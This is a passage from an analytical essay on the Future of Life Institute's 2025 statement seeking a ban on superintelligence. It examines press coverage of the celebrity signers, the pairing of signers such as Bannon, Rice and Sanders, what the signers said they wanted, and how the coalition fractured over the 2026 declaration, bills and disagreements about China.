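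Ten headlines are a small sample, but they focus heavily on famous signers. FBC News, a Fijian broadcaster, filed the story under "Entertainment". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) had no names in its headline but carried pictures of Harry, will.i.am and Bannon. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation that might have been expected to lead with Bannon, started its list of signers with Wozniak and Branson, followed by Bengio and Hinton.

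The scientists were more prominent in the articles than in the headlines. Nolan named Hinton, Bengio and Russell before any celebrity. O'Brien quoted Harry first and Russell second, then explained who Bengio and Hinton were. So the objection that celebrities displaced the scientists is largely true of the headlines and much less true of the articles, though many people see only the headline.

The Future of Life Institute has little cause to complain about the attention to Steve Bannon, since it placed him near the top of the list of signatories. It also enjoyed the unlikely pairing, asking in its newsletter who would have predicted that Bannon and Susan Rice would sign the same open letter. News editors were mostly responsible for Prince Harry's prominence.

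FLI might have needed famous names in any case. The 2023 extinction statement drew wide attention without royals, but its signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They were unlikely to call for a ban on superintelligence, which their companies were trying to build. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the heads of all the major US developers this time and had not expected them to sign.

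FLI donates to the publisher of at least one outlet that covered the launch, the AI policy publication Transformer, which disclosed this in its article. The article quotes no critic of the statement and ends by contrasting the public with "those in the driving seat", which is close to FLI's own message. But it also reports that the White House saw AI risk very differently, and despite the donation, its headline began with Meghan rather than following FLI's preferred order of names.

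Most of the coverage was amused rather than hostile. CBS News called its story *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*, Gizmodo wrote of an "eclectic group", and Futurism went with *Steves Unite*, after Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon. The best-known critics took little interest in who had signed. Ball and Krishnan attacked the policy in their posts about the statement on X, and Ball raised the signers' motives only later, in his debate with Tegmark. Most of the attention to the names therefore came from editors, while the named critics were mostly responsible for the controversy over the text. Nobody seems to have counted social media posts by less prominent people, so how much they contributed to either is unknown.

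### What non-experts can contribute

An actor's signature is no evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligence, so the objection about expertise is correct on that question. Some of the celebrities did comment on it. Stephen Fry, for example, claimed that superintelligence would be uncontrollable by definition, and his claim carries no more weight than anyone else's.

The same objection applies to some signers with grander credentials. Hardin advertised five Nobel laureates: Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, and Beatrice Fihn. Only Hinton won for work on AI. Wilczek won for work on the force that holds quarks together, and Mather for measuring radiation left over from the Big Bang. Fihn did not win a Nobel Prize herself, but led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Peace Prize in 2017. Her experience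 of campaigning for a global ban is arguably more relevant here than Wilczek's physics.

FLI's defenders can reasonably reply that the buy-in condition depends on what people want, and nobody needs a degree in computer science to say what they want. But that makes the public's opinion relevant, not the opinions of famous people in particular. A duke and a rapper are not representative of the public, and FLI's poll of 2,000 adults is far better evidence of what Americans want.

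Celebrities are more useful for publicity. FLI's stated aim is to create common knowledge, which requires a wide audience, and someone who never reads technology news may still see a story about Prince Harry. But FLI wanted people to know that "experts and public figures" oppose a rush to superintelligence, and someone who sees a headline about Harry and Bannon learns only about the public figures.

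Famous signers can also embarrass a campaign afterwards. Elon Musk was the most prominent name on FLI's 2023 pause letter, and O'Brien recalls that Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. Critics could then dismiss the letter as a trick to slow his competitors, whatever the other signers intended.

The attention might even help AI companies. Four months before the statement's launch, Salon (2025) quoted Acemoglu saying that talk of superintelligence helps these companies by raising their status and making it easier to attract funding. He then signed the statement, which drew wide attention to superintelligence. His two positions are compatible if a call for a ban restrains the companies more than it promotes them, but investors kept funding AI.

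No celebrities were among the speakers planned for a Senate briefing, where the aim was to persuade senators rather than attract readers. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the planned speakers for the hour-long meeting on 16 September 2026 as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk.

### Signing beside Bannon

The worry about Bannon is that respectable co-signers make him look more respectable. The closest thing to a developed version of this worry is a report in Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, about a different group. It covered a Manhattan town hall held by Humans First, an advocacy group that the Center for AI Safety helped to start. The three organisers who spoke had backgrounds in left-wing activism. Another organiser, Joe Allen, sat at the back of the room. He had left Bannon's podcast after five years to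 help found the group. Its director of conservative coalitions, Amy Kremer, had helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol.

The newsletter was concerned more with power than with reputation. A law on AI may need Democratic votes to pass, but the Trump administration would carry out a federal law, and officials such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, could enforce state ones. A left-wing campaigner could therefore help create powers for people she has spent years opposing. The same worry applies to FLI's statement, which does not specify an enforcer. Ball, on the other side of American politics, also fears an enforcer with too much power.

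The evidence is mixed on whether the association with FLI helped Bannon's reputation. He had a large audience before he signed, and signing one sentence about AI does not endorse a co-signer's other opinions. But FLI kept inviting him. In September 2026 he and Bernie Sanders both spoke at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) presented the two as opposite ends of American politics coming together, and CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* presented them similarly. Bannon is better known as a fierce partisan, so this bipartisan image was flattering, and he probably did gain something from the association.

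FLI also benefited from the mix of signers. In May 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon and Kremer, sent him a letter asking him to have AI vetted before release. Hinton could not have organised such a letter. It did not persuade the White House, where the prevailing view was still that light regulation would win the AI race.

When a journalist asked what Bannon, Rice and the faith leaders had in common, Tegmark replied, "They're all human." He told Ball that people would also work together against an alien invasion. His answers explain why the signers would support the same text, but not what Bannon gets out of it, and they will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is as dangerous as an invasion.

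No one is known to have publicly refused to sign, or publicly regretted signing, because of the other signatories. This is weak evidence that people were content with the mix, since those who turn down an open letter seldom announce it. Tegmark blamed the chief executives' absence on competition, saying they were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and could not risk letting others overtake them.

### What the signers said they wanted

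According to Shapira's transcript, Tegmark described the signers' motives to Ball based on conversations with many of them. He said Mullen cared most about loss of control, because a superintelligence that overthrew the US government would be a security threat just as a foreign army would. Bannon feared that American workers would end up depending on handouts. Faith leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity, and some disliked the idea of a rival to God. Tegmark said people in San Francisco joke about building the "San God", and he imagined a believer asking why anyone should help atheists build a new god to run things.

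The signers' published statements are plainer. Of the eleven signers Hardin quotes, five talk about control and two mention extinction. None mentions jobs, unless Harry's remark that AI should not "replace" humanity counts. The press release quotes two faith leaders, the evangelicals Moore and Kim, and neither mentions a rival god. Moore calls superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary, and objects that "nobody knows how to control" them. Kim also warns against machines "we cannot control", and both statements sound rather like Tegmark's account of the admiral.

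FLI chose these quotes, and a preacher may speak differently in private than in a press release. Tegmark's account of Bannon's views, however, matches what Bannon has said elsewhere, since Axios reports that he had been warning for more than a year about AI devastating jobs.

When asked about the signers, Tegmark also put Bernie Sanders among the people with economic worries, but Sanders probably did not sign. Hardin and O'Brien both list well-known politicians among the signers, several of them much less famous than Sanders, and neither mentions him. In his data centre bill, Sanders quoted the statement alongside warnings from other people. When he proposed his own ban in September 2026, Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. That would be an odd description of someone who had signed FLI's demand a year earlier, though a conditional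 ban might not count as outright. Tegmark may have been thinking of the wider movement.

On policy, the eleven statements point in several directions:

- Fry, Moore and the historian Yuval Noah Harari see no need for superintelligence at all, which suggests a ban without an end.
- Bengio wants to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so for him the ban is a stage on the way.
- Russell asks for adequate safety measures.
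- Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, writes about AGI as well, and says developers must not "unleash" it until they know it cannot escape control. That is a rule about release, not development.
- Gordon-Levitt's complaints are about products already on sale.
- Harry says that progress depends on "how wisely we steer", which is compatible with nearly any policy.

The signers share slightly more than the 30-word sentence. Fry, Moore, Harari, Robinson and Gordon-Levitt all accept useful AI but reject superintelligence, or at least the version the companies are promoting. Hardin makes the same distinction in the press release. Moore and Harari both use the phrase "completely unnecessary", which may be a coincidence or may come from a shared briefing.

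Ball predicted that many signers had "a much more nebulous set of concerns" than Tegmark's, and he feared that such people would use a regulator for other ends. The signers' statements support his prediction. Whether his fear is justified depends on how capable a system must be before each concern applies. Rivalry with God is the narrowest motive on Tegmark's list, because it doesn't apply to specialized tools such as protein-folding programs. Mullen's concern covers only systems strong enough to escape human control. Fear of economic dependence applies much more widely, since ordinary software can put people out of work, and Gordon-Levitt's complaints apply to the chatbots of 2025. On Tegmark's account, the faith leaders are therefore the least likely to extend a ban to less capable systems, though they may have looked like the odd ones out among the signers.

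People can also agree on a principle without sharing a reason for it. In the late 1940s the philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that thinkers with opposing ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Governments took until 1966 to turn it into binding law, and they split it into two treaties, partly because the Cold War blocs disagreed about which rights mattered. FLI's coalition ran into a similar problem in under a year.

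### From the declaration to the bills

In January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott in New Orleans at the invitation of AI safety advocates. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in. The group included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, people who had drafted Sanders to run for president, and MAGA commentators.

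FLI published the result in March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Bengio, Bannon and Rice, core signers of the 2025 statement, signed again, and the declaration now has the signatures of 908 individuals and 313 organisations. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) listed progressives, unions and faith groups among the backers. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Joe Allen called the text "the product of painstaking consensus" and said it had brought together everyone from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "quasi-Luddites".

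The consensus was easier to reach because the declaration has 33 principles. A church can sign because of the principle on family bonds, and a union because of the one on shared prosperity. Only one principle repeats the 2025 statement's demand to prohibit superintelligence, so signing the declaration is weaker evidence of support for that demand than signing the statement.

One of the lead signers, Mustafa Suleyman, shows how little the principle binds those who sign it. He runs AI at Microsoft, and in November 2025 he announced a team there to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning a kind that stays under human control. Four months later he and Bannon both signed a text that repeats FLI's demand. He may think the demand does not cover his kind of superintelligence, or that its conditions will be met in time.

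The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, supported only "the spirit" of the principles and published its own supplement. In it, the institute asked for AI that does not displace workers and for workers to help decide when and how companies develop it. None of the eight policies it listed mentions superintelligence. The supplement is the best evidence for Ball's prediction that some of the coalition would want a say over ordinary automation, although the institute stated its aims openly rather than hiding them in a ban.

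By September the disagreements extended to foreign policy as well as jobs. At the Pro-Human Assembly, Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, China's president, to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic rules. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, concluded that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those should be. Still, Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of tech "oligarchs".

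Then Sanders and Casar published their bill, and the coalition narrowed further. Wu (2026) reported on it for Semafor under the headline *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Sanders wanted it to be an election issue, saying that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". That may have helped his side in the midterms, but it gave Republicans a reason to keep away. The other prominent support that month also came from the left. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*. According to Roll Call, Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". FLI had hoped to reach his supporters through Bannon.

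The split does not follow party lines exactly. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a conservative, signed the May letter to Trump with Bannon, but he is closer to Sanders on China. In September he called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, though he would not endorse Sanders's ban. Bannon might like that MIRI's draft treaty cuts outsiders off from AI chips, but the treaty also makes China a joint leader, which is about as far from his quarantine as a treaty could get.
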